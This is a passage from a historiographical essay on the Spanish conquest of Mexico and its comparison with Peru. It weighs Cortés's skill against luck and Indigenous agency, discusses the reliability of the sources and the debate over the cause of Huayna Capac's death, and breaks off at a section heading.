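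### Did Cortés divide and rule?

In the older reading, Cortés noticed these quarrels, played the rivals off against one another and ended up ruling them all. *Narrando a Conquista* (Kalil and Fernandes, 2019) traces the tradition behind this reading to the American historian William Prescott. His *History of the Conquest of Mexico* (1843) centred on Cortés's heroic genius and relied heavily on Spanish chroniclers, many of whom had exaggerated his deeds and played down what Indigenous people did. In a newer version, published in 1982, the linguist Tzvetan Todorov argued that Cortés won mainly because he gathered and interpreted information better than Moctezuma. The historian Inga Clendinnen objected that this still treated Europeans as intellectually more advanced, when the records show misunderstandings on both sides.

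In the newer reading, local states used the Spaniards. Restall, Laura Matthew, Michel Oudijk and Navarrete have all argued versions of it. Dyck reports that Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies", because it puts the Spaniards at the centre when local leaders often made the alliances. In *La guerra según los indígenas conquistadores*, Navarrete (2021) describes the besiegers as a growing, constantly changing coalition of independent forces, each pursuing its own interests. He calls the whole conflict a Mesoamerican war in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan*. Bueno goes further in her interview and calls Cortés a puppet in Indigenous hands.

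Hassig makes the most detailed argument for local initiative. He holds that the Tlaxcalans proposed the alliance and that Indigenous leaders probably commanded the large armies. In his 2016 article, however, he bases the claim about command largely on the tiny Spanish share of the army, and there is no record of who gave most of the orders.

The allies' behaviour after the defeat of 30 June 1521 is a better test. Restall writes that tens of thousands of them went home to Tetzcoco, Chalco, Cholula and dozens of other places. Cortés could not stop them and punished nobody for leaving. Hassig notes that support often rose and fell with the fighting in Mesoamerican wars. A ruler who misjudged the outcome might suffer politically, but nobody treated his departure as treason. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Cortés controlled the coalition.

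But the newer reading does not easily explain why the siege stalled. Most of the allies left while the Mexica had the Spaniards trapped in their camps, yet they could have carried on alone if the Spaniards were useful but inessential in a local war. According to Hassig, the allies returned when they saw that the Spaniards had not been beaten. Restall emphasises a later moment in July, when the Mexica retreated to the Tlatelolco district and people came back in large numbers for the end of the siege. Some groups may have been waiting for proof that the Spaniards could still fight, and others for proof that the Mexica were losing.

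On either account, local rulers decided for themselves whether to fight, and Spanish strength was one of their main considerations. Cortés could also influence their decisions by keeping information from them. Some might have gone home earlier if they had known his gunpowder might run out.

### Cholula and causal revisionism

The massacre at Cholula in October 1519 looks very different in the two readings. It is Hassig's main example of causal revisionism, because he accepts that the massacre happened but rejects the Spaniards' claim that a plot provoked it.

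Unlike an ordinary counterfactual, this method keeps the event fixed, so the historian doesn't have to predict what would have happened otherwise. Hassig thinks it suits Mexico partly because the recorded explanations often come from people justifying their own actions.

He has suggested two different causes for the massacre. In his 2001 article on counterfactuals, he argues that it was mainly Cortés's own decision, and that it protected the Spanish route to Vera Cruz, Cortés's only source of powder and shot, and warned other cities.

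In *Xicotencatl*, Hassig gives the Tlaxcalans the main role in the Cholula massacre. They had little reason to trust Cortés, who had arrived with Aztec subjects and chased the first small party of Tlaxcalans he met. Attacking Cholula, an Aztec ally, would test his loyalty and commit him to their side. It would also win back a city only a day's march away. Maxixcatzin had the most to gain, because his family had ties to Cholula and had lost influence when the city changed sides. Hassig presumes that the rulers who took power after the massacre were related to Tlaxcalan nobles.

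The two explanations could both be right. In *Xicotencatl*, Hassig argues that the Tlaxcalans must have prompted the visit because Cholula was not on the way to Tenochtitlan. But Cholula could have been a detour for an army marching west from Tlaxcala and still have threatened the road to the coast once that army had moved on. Cortés and the Tlaxcalans may both have wanted the attack, and if so, asking which of them was using the other isn't very useful.

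Causal revisionism is better at discrediting an old explanation than at identifying the right replacement, as Hassig's account of the Cholula massacre shows. His argument against the plot rests on checkable facts, such as the time a messenger needed to reach Tenochtitlan. His argument for a Tlaxcalan scheme depends mostly on who benefited, and several people did. The massacre itself doesn't help distinguish between the alternatives, because each is meant to explain it. Hassig acknowledges that he can't prove his versions are superior, but argues that they draw on more evidence, give Indigenous interests a role and explain otherwise puzzling actions.

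### The hanging of Xicotencatl the Younger

Hassig applies the same method to the death of Xicotencatl the Younger. In the spring of 1521 Cortés asked Tlaxcala for more troops for the siege, and Xicotencatl and Chichimecateuctli each brought an army to Tetzcoco. According to the Spanish accounts, Xicotencatl slipped off home that night, either to see a woman he loved or to seize power while the other leaders were away. Cortés sent men after him and had him hanged for desertion.

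Hassig finds several problems with this story. Xicotencatl supposedly went to seize power, yet he left behind the army he had just marched with for three days. If he had been plotting with the Aztecs, he could have fled to Tenochtitlan, which was much closer. Bernal Díaz wrote that Chichimecateuctli discovered the departure, but it is odd that a rival would notice before Xicotencatl's own men. Cortés, who wrote soonest after the events, never mentioned the desertion or the hanging, and the accounts that do mention them date from decades later.

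Hassig sees a political motive. Maxixcatzin had died of smallpox, and his successor was a boy of 12 or 13, so Xicotencatl was again the strongest man in Tlaxcala. He had opposed the alliance with the Spaniards in 1519 and again after they fled Tenochtitlan. By the spring of 1521 the ships were ready and Cortés had a second powerful ally in Tetzcoco, so he could risk offending some of the Tlaxcalans. Chichimecateuctli stood to become Tlaxcala's chief general.

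In his 2016 article, Hassig offers a more innocent reason for the departure. The war season had ended, and Xicotencatl was probably going home as the farming season began. Cortés then used his absence as an excuse to remove an unenthusiastic ally and warn others who might leave. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require anyone to have invented the departure.

One of Hassig's arguments is weaker than it looks. He points out that Cortés punished no other ally for leaving, including the many who left after 30 June. Those many left after the hanging, when the Spaniards were under siege in their own camps and could hardly have punished tens of thousands of people. Cortés's leniency at that point is weak evidence of how seriously he took desertion in the spring.

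It is also unclear how dangerous Xicotencatl was. Hassig himself notes that Xicotencatl had about four months after Maxixcatzin's death to turn Tlaxcala against the Spaniards, and there is no record that he tried. Hassig suspects that Xicotencatl had opposed them mainly to gain power at home and had less reason to once his rival was dead. If so, Cortés killed a man who was no longer much of a threat, perhaps because Chichimecateuctli encouraged him to.

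The hanging is some of the best evidence for the older reading, because a figurehead could not have killed one of Tlaxcala's most powerful men and kept its army. But Cortés got away with it partly because other Tlaxcalans benefited or were willing to accept it. Díaz wrote, in a passage quoted by Executed Today, that many Tlaxcalans told him Xicotencatl's own father had advised Cortés to put his son to death. That may be true, but it was also convenient to say once the son was dead and the alliance had to continue.

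### What Tlaxcala won and lost

Hassig reports that when the Spaniards returned in July 1520, Tlaxcala's rulers renewed the alliance but demanded more in return, including lordship over Cholula, Huexotzinco and Tepeyacac. Cortés attacked Tepeyacac within a few weeks. Hassig suggests the Tlaxcalans may have been testing him again. The campaign also served Cortés's own interests, though he was in no position to refuse.

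When Tenochtitlan fell, the Tlaxcalans had reason to be pleased. The roughly 1,000 Spaniards present were far from controlling Mexico, and Restall thinks Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were well placed to become the region's leading powers. For the rest of the century, according to Carballo, the Tlaxcalans pressed for semi-autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic". They also kept fighting in Spanish wars, from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

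The Tlaxcalans' effort to protect their position affected how they told the story. The historian Diego Muñoz Camargo sailed to Spain to present a history of Tlaxcala to King Philip II. One of its illustrations shows local people bringing Cortés turkeys and other food at a place where other sources record fighting. The Otomi, who lived on Tlaxcala's northern frontier and fought the Spaniards first, painted their own version, in which horsemen behead people. Cortés had exaggerated his control over the Tlaxcalans, and they later exaggerated their loyalty to him. Both had reason to hide how independently Tlaxcala had acted, so the surviving sources may understate the case for the newer reading. However, Muñoz Camargo is also one of Hassig's sources for the terms of 1520, and he had a motive to describe generous promises because he was defending Tlaxcala's privileges.

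The Tlaxcalans did not get the regional power they had bargained for. Instead, they and their neighbours became subjects of the Spanish king. Carballo explains that they misjudged the bargain because they were used to indirect rule, whereas Spain intended to rule directly. Brokmann (2021) writes that the aims of the Spaniards and their allies drifted further apart until, after some decades, Mexico had become a completely different society.

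Historians still disagree about how much the allies lost. Miguel León-Portilla, who published a famous collection of Aztec accounts in 1959, thought the conquest was as disastrous for Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco as for the other Nahuas, because they all lost their old culture. Charles Gibson, who studied local records from after the conquest, argued that Spanish rule gave local lords back some of their independence. Both may be partly right, since León-Portilla was writing about a whole civilisation and Gibson about the government of particular communities.

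Tlaxcala's later losses don't show that Cortés controlled it in 1521. Its rulers could have made a sensible bargain and still lost out as more Spaniards arrived and epidemics killed much of the population. They misjudged what the Spaniards would do after the war, but they may still have used Spanish help skilfully to win it.

### Was the disunity luck?

Hassig observes that there was no "Indian" side in 1521, only Tlaxcalan, Aztec, Tetzcocan and other interests. The Tlaxcalans had no more reason to be loyal to the Mexica than to the Spaniards, and much more reason to dislike the Mexica. *México a través de los siglos*, a Mexican national history published in 1889, described the Aztec world as fragile because it lacked national unity, but that applies a modern idea to people who did not share it.

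This disunity lasted because the Aztecs ruled indirectly, which left in place many local rulers who could side with an invader. Disputes within ruling families were also common. Hassig lists Cuitlahua's opposition to Moctezuma and the quarrels in Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala. *¿Quién conquistó México?* argues that backing newcomers against established rulers was an old Mesoamerican tradition that also explains the fall of earlier powers such as Tula and Azcapotzalco.

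By the definitions used here, disunity was therefore a structural advantage for any strong outsider. The Aztecs had also benefited from it, building their empire by taking on city-states that rarely acted together. But the Spaniards had weapons that local states wanted, and they had no history of collecting tribute from those states.

The particular quarrels Cortés found were more a matter of luck. If he had arrived in 1515, Huexotzinco would have been on the Aztec side and Cholula on Tlaxcala's. He would still have found enemies of the Aztecs, but different ones. He also did not cause the rivalry between Ixtlilxochitl and Coanacoch and could not have planned on it. Without that rivalry, he might have had to fight for Tetzcoco or build his ships somewhere less convenient.

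Suppose, using invented numbers, that an invader approaches ten states and each has an independent 30% chance of joining him. Any particular state will probably refuse, but he has about a 97% chance of gaining at least one ally. If he needs at least three to besiege the capital, his chance falls to about 62%, so he needs more luck to assemble a large enough coalition than to find some help.

The states' decisions depended on one another. Each ruler who joined made joining safer for the next, and a serious defeat could send them all home, as the Spaniards learned in June 1521. The first large ally was therefore especially important. Tlaxcala's decision to ally with Cortés in September 1519 gave other rulers a reason to take him seriously, and it came after a council dispute that could have gone the other way.

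## Did Cortés outwit his opponents?

Cortés did not cause the council dispute in Tlaxcala, but he still had to make good use of the resulting alliance. His admirers believe he outwitted nearly everyone he dealt with, including Moctezuma, Narváez and his own governor. This is hard to check, because most of what we know about his decisions comes from people who wanted to praise him, share the credit or explain their own defeat.

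### Who told the story, and why

The historian Camilla Townsend notes in *Burying the White Gods* that Cortés's letters to King Charles are the only accounts that an eyewitness undoubtedly wrote at the time. Cortés had to excuse his disobedience in them, but he also had a legal problem. Charles could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that his subjects won in a just war. So Cortés had good reason to write that Moctezuma had accepted Charles as his lord soon after the Spaniards arrived, since the Mexica who later drove them out would then count as rebels. He wrote this almost a year after the supposed submission, when he had lost the city and needed the king's support to retake it. We should expect such letters to exaggerate how much he controlled and foresaw.

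Francisco López de Gómara, the chaplain of Cortés's later years, never went to Mexico. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, describes how Gómara based his 1552 history on Cortés's letters and compared him with the great generals of Greece and Rome. When Gómara agrees with Cortés, he is usually repeating him, so their agreement is weak evidence. Gómara also portrayed Pizarro as illiterate and greedy, which made Cortés look nobler. Spain soon banned the history, but by the end of the century it had gone through ten Italian and nine French editions. Later admirers supposed that Cortés had learned from Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which was not printed until 1532, after the conquest.

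Bernal Díaz wrote about forty years after the war and emphasized the courage and suffering of the ordinary soldiers, including himself, so he tended to give them credit that Gómara had given to Cortés. Grunberg (2022), in *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, still values Bernal Díaz highly because he names many conquistadors who appear only occasionally in the archives, and historians can compare his details with those records.

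The main Nahua account is Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex, which Sahagún organised. His Indigenous assistants wrote the Nahuatl text, drawing on interviews with old men in the 1550s. The historian James Lockhart noticed that it reads like two documents. The part before the massacre at the festival of Toxcatl is full of comets and other omens, and it portrays Moctezuma as terrified. The part after it is closer to a military record. Townsend thinks this is because the old men had probably fought in the war when they were young, but none of them had sat in Moctezuma's council.

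Sahagún's assistants also had a motive for including the omens. They came from the leading families of Tenochtitlan, and people blamed those families for failing to foresee the Spaniards. Omens would show that their fathers and grandfathers had known what was coming. The omens closely match passages in Greek and Latin books that the assistants could have read. Their version makes the Spanish entry into the city look fated, with little role for Cortés's skill or Moctezuma's judgement.

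Pastor (2018), in *En torno a la construcción y conservación del mito de la Conquista*, concludes that the familiar story based on Cortés's letters cannot be accepted as history. That is reasonable for what Cortés and Moctezuma said to each other, but we have better evidence for what they did, because other soldiers and Nahua writers recorded many of the same events for different reasons.

### The case for skill

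Cortés was most skillful in dealing with other Spaniards. He survived two mutinies, took over Narváez's army, and defended his actions with legal arguments. In Mexico News Daily's *Historian’s book strives to better understand Mexico’s Spanish invaders*, the historian Fernando Cervantes explains that one argument relied on a principle of medieval Castilian law, *obedezco pero no cumplo* ("I obey but do not comply"). It let a subject acknowledge an order without carrying it out if local conditions made that unwise. Cortés also argued that no order recalling him had ever come from the king himself.

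Cervantes calls Cortés "the most able of the conquistadors" and gives most weight to his recovery from the defeat of June 1520, after which, Cervantes thinks, most Spaniards would have gone home. While living in Tenochtitlan, Cortés had noticed that the city depended on food from outside, and he planned the next campaign around cutting off its supplies. Townsend describes how he sent two expeditions with treasure to buy horses and weapons, and built forts along the road to the sea before he moved against the city. By 28 April 1521 he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and harquebusiers, and about 700 other foot soldiers.

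Cortés had some luck with these reinforcements, because seven ships with men and supplies reached the coast before his own buyers could return. But the ships came because news of Mexico had spread after he sent his first messengers to Spain in 1519, so he had helped to bring them.

Cortés also depended on Malintzin, whom the Spaniards called Marina. She came to them in Tabasco in 1519 as one of a group of enslaved women, and she spoke both Nahuatl and Maya. At first she translated Nahuatl into Maya for Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya for years after a shipwreck, and Aguilar translated the Maya into Spanish. Cortés met her by pure luck, since he did not know that she existed, but he showed judgement in recognising what she could do for him.

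Malintzin probably did more than translate. According to Townsend, Cortés learned from his translators how the Aztecs treated the states they ruled, and that his best plan was to turn those states against them. Grunberg praises Cortés for quickly seeing that rebellion was brewing in the empire, but some of this insight may have been Malintzin's. We can't tell how much, because the sources mostly record her speaking for others.

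### Restall's ordinary captain

Matthew Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Cortés was no genius. In Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017), he said that his earlier book on the myths of the conquest had not gone far enough, and that many supposed facts turned out to have been invented about 500 years ago. According to a HistoryNet review, Restall portrays Cortés as "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky and did little more than survive a war among Indigenous peoples.

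Restall first argues from the rest of Cortés's life that he was "an ordinary man of ordinary abilities", as quoted in the New York Review of Books. Cortés spent about fifteen years in the Caribbean before 1519, partly as a notary and as secretary to Governor Velázquez. Reviewers of Restall's book differ on whether he took part in the conquest of Cuba in 1511, but if he did, it was as a follower. Cañizares-Esguerra adds, in a review that shares the book's title, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, that Cortés later led expeditions to Honduras and California and was incompetent at both.

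The years before 1519 prove little about Cortés's ability to command, because he had not yet led an army. His later failures are better evidence. They are what we would expect if he was an ordinary captain who had been very lucky once, but they also fit a captain whose main talent was for politics and who did well in Mexico because there were so many rivalries between city-states for him to exploit. One success and two failures under such different conditions can't settle which he was.

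Restall also argues that people other than Cortés made most of the decisions. In Restall's account, Cortés's captains, who led groups of men from the same families and towns, chose what the expedition did. The Tlaxcalans then chose its route to Tenochtitlan and planned the massacre at Cholula. Grunberg replies that Cortés consulted his captains at important moments but always made the final decision himself. The hanging of Xicotencatl the Younger supports Grunberg, at least for 1521. Restall's account is more plausible for the autumn of 1519, when the Spaniards were weak and did not know the country.

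If Restall is right about the captains, Cortés looks luckier, but the conquest also depended less on him than his admirers think. A group of capable officers could have carried on if he had died.

In a severe review of the book, Grunberg complains that Restall draws on operas and *Star Wars* alongside archival documents, and doesn't separate eyewitnesses from people who wrote down what they had heard. He also disputes Restall's figures of 450 men leaving Cuba with Cortés and up to 3,000 Spaniards taking part in all. His own counts are almost 600 and about 2,100. Restall gives Tenochtitlan only 60,000 people, about a quarter of Townsend's figure. Grunberg says Restall offers no proof for this, and suspects he lowered the number to make a mainly Tlaxcalan victory more believable.

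Most of these errors do not affect the argument about Cortés's ability. A more relevant objection is to Restall's claim that the story of Moctezuma's submission to the king is false. The New York Review of Books points out that several soldiers who were present also described the submission, some of them at an official inquiry in 1526 where they were trying to damage Cortés. Restall's book ignores this testimony.

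This testimony is weaker than it seems, however. Cortés's enemies in the army had fought in the same war and shared its rewards, so they too needed it to be legal. They had also heard Moctezuma through two translations. *The Conquest of Mexico*, in the London Review of Books, asks whether Cortés mistook Mexican courtesy for subservience. Miguel Pastrana Flores, in the volume edited by Huber and Schwaller, argues that the surrender the Spaniards described was incompatible with Nahua ideas of government. Even Grunberg thinks Moctezuma's submission is very probably false. The witnesses may have heard a gracious speech of welcome, but their testimony is poor evidence that Cortés persuaded Moctezuma to give up his throne.

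### Did the Aztecs think the Spaniards were gods?

Whether Cortés outwitted Moctezuma depends as much on Moctezuma as on Cortés. Prescott's 1843 history presents Moctezuma as a ruler who had lost the will to fight because of superstition. Montesquieu had already made a similar argument in the eighteenth century, writing that Moctezuma could have killed the Spaniards when they arrived, or starved them without any risk, but attacked them only with prayers and sacrifices.

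Montesquieu added that if a philosopher like Descartes had taught the Mexicans a hundred years earlier that nature follows mechanical laws, Cortés could never have destroyed their empire with a handful of men. Montaigne, writing in the sixteenth century, had instead imagined the Spaniards without their tricks, metal and guns, and without the surprise these caused. He concluded that they would have had no chance.

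Todorov, in *The Morality of Conquest*, discusses both and objects that Montaigne treats guns and the ability to adapt quickly as if they were detachable. They came from a whole way of life, so removing them would change the two societies in other ways too. Montesquieu's counterfactual does even worse by the minimal rewrite rule.

Todorov argued that Cortés won by handling information better. In his account, the Spaniards mainly communicated with other people and asked what they should do, while the Aztecs mainly communicated with the world, through signs and omens, and asked how they could know. He concluded that the Aztecs were bad at improvising and that a belief in the Spaniards' divinity paralysed them.

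Inga Clendinnen's work on the Mexica warriors, which Townsend summarises, is hard to reconcile with this. The warriors respected the horses but despised the men. When they could, they killed Spaniards with a blow to the back of the head, as they did criminals, and in the last campaign they sacrificed captives mainly to frighten the others. Nothing suggests that they consulted astrologers before fighting. According to Cañizares-Esguerra, Clendinnen also showed that there was no Machiavellian logic behind Cortés's strategy. So she doubted both parts of the usual account, that the Aztecs were helpless and that Cortés was calculating.

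Townsend goes further and argues that the Aztecs never seriously believed the Spaniards were gods. Cortés never claimed that they did. The story that he was the god Quetzalcoatl, due to return the year he landed, appears in no source from before the conquest. The historian Susan Gillespie examined every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl and found that the full story did not exist until Sahagún edited the Florentine Codex in the 1560s. The codex also says the Mexica took Grijalva for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the idea that Cortés happened to arrive in the year the god was expected.

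Townsend's argument about Cholula is weaker. She thinks it odd that the one city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was prominent was also the one that attacked Cortés on his way inland, but Hassig doubts that the attack happened.

The Nahuas did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god", but the word could also mean a dangerous spirit or a person who played the part of a god in a ceremony. The Nahuas normally named people after their city or social role, and they knew neither for the Spaniards.

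Bernal Díaz tells a story that makes sense only with this wider meaning. Cortés sent an old musketeer called Heredia, who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, to help some local allies against the Aztecs. Heredia fired shots in the air as he walked through the forest, and the allies' chiefs told other towns that they were bringing a *teule*, the Spanish form of the word. The chiefs seem to have been presenting him as a frightening sorcerer, not worshipping him.

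Grunberg, unlike Townsend, thinks the conquistadors' own accounts and Indigenous sources confirm that many Mexica at first believed the Spaniards were divine and were therefore less willing to fight them. He also thinks Cortés deliberately encouraged this belief by displaying horses and guns, and that it faded once the Mexica had seen the Spaniards up close. Such displays may have unsettled some people, but the Indigenous accounts date from at least two decades after the war, so they are weak evidence of what the Mexica believed in 1519. Townsend seems more likely to be right. If so, Cortés neither had the luck to arrive on a prophesied date nor showed skill in exploiting it.

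### What was Moctezuma trying to do?

Moctezuma had ruled for almost twenty years, and he took careful precautions. After the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, he had men watch the sea. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, boats and "deer", as the Nahuas called horses. Messengers followed the Spaniards inland and reported so often that some were arriving at his palace as others left. He offered Cortés annual tribute if he would turn back, and Townsend thinks he tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed while they were still far away.

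She argues that Moctezuma let the Spaniards in because of the politics of the valley. Neighbouring cities put up with Mexica arrogance partly because Mexica rule brought them peace. A long battle with heavy losses just outside the capital would have shown these cities that Moctezuma could not protect them. Even if he had enough elite warriors to beat 300 Spaniards, as Hassig believes, winning could still have lost him his subjects' support.

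Restall argues that Moctezuma lured the Spaniards in to add them to his collection, which included a zoo, gardens and a palace for people with unusual bodies. Letras Libres (2019) calls this interpretation inventive and unusual, and notes that in Restall's version he would have sacrificed them if necessary. The New York Review of Books accepts that Moctezuma drew the Spaniards in but says the idea of a collection goes too far. I agree, since owning a zoo doesn't explain why he admitted armed men allied with his enemies. It is simpler to suppose that he wanted to study them where he could control their food and movements.

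Francis Brooks, who also questioned the scale of the smallpox epidemic, disputed Cortés's claims to have seized Moctezuma in November 1519 and governed through him all winter. Between November and May, Cortés made no effort to tell anyone outside Mexico about his triumph, although his men could have built a ship. His letters also describe Moctezuma as a prisoner at one moment and in command the next.

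Townsend puts the arrest in April 1520, when Narváez landed. The friar Diego Durán wrote that Moctezuma's captivity lasted eighty days, which fits that date. The Annals of Tlatelolco, the earliest known Indigenous account, also place it after Cortés found he had to leave for the coast. Grunberg objects that many witnesses testified to the imprisonment, but their evidence fits an arrest in April as well as one in November.

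If Townsend is right, the Spaniards spent most of the winter as guests, and Cortés's most famous coup, the seizure of Moctezuma, was an emergency measure. He needed a hostage to persuade Narváez's men that he controlled the country and to stop the Mexica from attacking him. This took nerve, but it was not a plan for ruling an empire, and it ended in revolt within about three months. Moctezuma was also still pursuing his own aims. In most accounts he told Cortés about Narváez's fleet, and Cervantes thinks he used the news to get Cortés out of the city.

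### Talent and experience

Several of Cortés's cleverest moves were established methods. By 1519 the Spaniards had spent 27 years in the Caribbean and were used to founding towns and claiming land in the king's name. They also had customary contracts for expeditions, under which a private captain paid the costs and took the risks while the king shared the gains. Cortés, a former notary, would naturally have known these legal methods. *Old World Princes And New World Potentates* describes how the early conquistadors sought out the highest authority wherever they went, and Townsend calls seizing an enemy ruler an ancient European tactic.

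The Spaniards also wrote things down and printed them. Amerigo Vespucci suggested in print in 1504 that Columbus had found a New World, and in 1509 the Spanish crown forbade its officials to obstruct reports from the Indies. In the summer of 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels.

Moctezuma was good at collecting information about the Spaniards but had no comparable earlier case to draw on. Durán's informant said that Moctezuma asked priests and sages from across the kingdom to search their books and traditions for any mention of the strangers, and they found none. Only one man gave him anything useful, a warning that the first Spaniards had come to scout the way and that others would follow.

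This weakens Todorov's theory. He asks why the Spaniards did not freeze when they met beardless people with a strange religion and language. The simplest answer is that they had been meeting such people since 1492. The Mexica had no such experience with Europeans, which may explain the difference in reactions that Todorov attributes to two ways of thinking.

This kind of experience was a structural advantage because any Spanish captain from the Caribbean could have drawn on it. It had limits, since nothing on the islands resembled Tenochtitlan, and it gave Cortés no advantage over Narváez, who had the same Caribbean background. Cortés's victory over him is some of the best evidence for Cortés's talent, though by then he had spent a year in Mexico and had gold to give away.

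Cortés's decisions were skilful, and he deserves credit for them, but for the Spanish side it was largely an accident that he was the one making them. Velázquez chose him and then tried to replace him. His leadership wasn't completely random, because such expeditions attracted ambitious men and a weak captain might not have survived the first mutiny. Still, if only one captain in ten had been as able, Spain would have needed seven expeditions for a better-than-even chance of at least one such leader, whereas all seven would have had the Caribbean experience.

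Other people can also learn from what one talented man works out. In 1522 a printer in Seville published Cortés's account of his march and his capture of Moctezuma, and dozens of editions followed in several languages. After that, a captain could think of seizing an emperor without being as inventive as Cortés.

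## Was the conquest of Peru the same story again?

Eleven years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with about half as many men as Cortés had taken inland. The Inca empire stretched down the Andes from southern Colombia to northern Chile. Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025) puts its population at 8 to 10 million, of whom only about 100,000 were ethnic Incas. If Peru fell for the same reasons as Mexico, Cortés's personal luck explains less than it seems to. But the two conquests differed in important ways, and Pizarro knew about the conquest of Mexico.

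### From civil war to Vilcabamba

The Inca ruler Huayna Capac and his heir, Ninan Cuyochi, both died in the mid or late 1520s. Two of Huayna Capac's other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, then fought over the empire. Huascar held the capital, Cusco, in the southern highlands of Peru. Atahualpa had his father's veteran army around Quito in the north, and his generals defeated and captured Huascar in 1532.

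Pizarro had explored the coast as far as the Inca port of Tumbes by 1528. He then went to Spain for a royal licence and returned with a new expedition. In September 1532 he marched inland with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback, and climbed into the Andes to the town of Cajamarca. Atahualpa was nearby with an army that Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* puts at about 40,000.

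On 15 November one of Pizarro's captains, Hernando de Soto, rode to the Inca camp. According to Cartwright's *Conquistador*, de Soto read Atahualpa the Requirement, a legal text that demanded submission to Spain. Atahualpa agreed to visit the Spaniards in town the next day. He arrived on a litter with several thousand attendants, who carried few weapons, while the Spaniards hid in the buildings around the square. A friar came out and offered him a religious book, which Atahualpa threw to the ground. The Spaniards fired their guns and charged into the crowd, and Pizarro took Atahualpa alive. Spanish witnesses reported 2,000 or more Inca dead and no deaths among their own soldiers.

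Atahualpa offered to fill a room once with gold and twice with silver in return for his freedom. Over the next eight months the Spaniards collected and melted down about six tonnes of gold and nearly twelve of silver. Meanwhile, Atahualpa had Huascar killed, and Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, arrived with about 150 more men. In July 1533 the Spaniards executed Atahualpa on what Macmillan calls trumped-up charges.

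They then marched south, fought several battles against Atahualpa's generals and entered Cusco in November. Pizarro recognised Manco Inca, a half-brother of the two rivals, as ruler. Manco cooperated at first but rebelled in 1536. He besieged about 190 Spaniards in Cusco for about ten months, with an army that Spanish writers put at 100,000 to 200,000. Another Inca army attacked Lima, the new Spanish capital on the coast. Both attacks failed, and Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a remote forested region north-west of Cusco. He and his sons maintained an Inca state there until 1572, when the Spaniards captured and beheaded its last ruler, Tupac Amaru.

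The conquest of Peru continued long after the ambush at Cajamarca, though many accounts treat the ambush as the whole conquest. An Inca state outlived Atahualpa by 39 years. Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* rejects those accounts and describes the conquest as an uncertain, disruptive process. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* likewise treats the ambush as only one part of it. Luck at Cajamarca could explain how Pizarro caught Atahualpa, but not why the Spaniards were still in Cusco when Manco's siege ended.

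### What killed Huayna Capac?

In the standard account, smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro and killed Huayna Capac and his heir, which led to the civil war. The bioarchaeologist Haagen Klaus told CIDRAP that first contact in the Andes "was not made by Pizarro, but a pathogen". *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) lists the Andes among the well-documented cases of Old World disease arriving before the invaders.

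McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, argue that Huayna Capac's death from smallpox is poorly documented. McCaa had defended the reality of the Mexican epidemic of 1520, so he was not sceptical about smallpox in general. Many kinds of sources describe the first outbreak in Mexico and the death of Cuitlahua, but the evidence for Peru is mostly brief references in chronicles, few of which state clearly that Huayna Capac died of smallpox. McCaa and colleagues call the evidence for any smallpox epidemic there before 1558 "thin and contradictory". They open with a 1565 description of Manco's son Titu Cusi, then about forty, which mentions smallpox marks on his face. The scars show that smallpox had reached the Incas by then, but he could have caught it decades after the death of his grandfather, Huayna Capac.

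Even the date and place of Huayna Capac's death are uncertain. EBSCO's *Incan military history* ends his reign in 1525. According to CIDRAP, he fell ill in what is now Colombia and died in 1527, while PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* places the epidemic in his camp near Quito in the spring of 1528. The chronicler Juan de Betanzos, who had married into Atahualpa's family, described a skin disease. Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa, writing later, mentioned fevers, smallpox and measles in different passages.

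The Interamerican Institute prefers bartonellosis, which the Peruvian scholar Pablo Patrón suggested in 1894. It is a native bacterial disease that causes fever and skin lesions and is still found in the Andes. In the Institute's account, a messenger told Huayna Capac that many of his relatives had already died in Cusco, about 1,500 km away, and he then fell ill on the coast of Ecuador. This order counts against a disease travelling south from the Spanish settlements in Panama, which should have reached Ecuador first, but some historians think smallpox could also have entered from the east. The deaths in Cusco are also hard to explain by bartonellosis, because sandflies spread it mainly in lower valleys.

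The smallpox genomes from Chile can't settle the argument, because nobody can date the two infections precisely. Scott reports in *Ancient Smallpox DNA Hidden in Two Chilean Mummies* that the first widely accepted outbreak in Chile came in 1561. Khrystyne Tschinkel, who reviewed the study, has also diagnosed smallpox from bone lesions in two toddlers of the Chimú, a people the Incas had conquered. She told CIDRAP it is odd that archaeologists have not found the millions of people who supposedly died of disease.

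The cause of Huayna Capac's death affects how lucky Pizarro was. If it was smallpox, the civil war was partly an unplanned result of Spanish contact, and similar contact could have destabilised other states. If it was a native disease, the Spaniards had no part in causing the war and simply arrived at a good time. Either way, disease played a different role than in Mexico, where smallpox struck Tenochtitlan between two Spanish attacks and killed many of its defenders. There is no clear evidence of an epidemic in Atahualpa's army in 1532, and he had 40,000 men within reach when the Spaniards captured him. Peru therefore suggests that a small Spanish force could capture an American ruler and enter his capital without an epidemic during the campaign.

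Disease and colonial rule cut the population later. Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s indicate it fell by about 50% in about 30 years. This decline helps explain why Spanish rule lasted, but not what happened at Cajamarca.

### Steel and horses in the mountains

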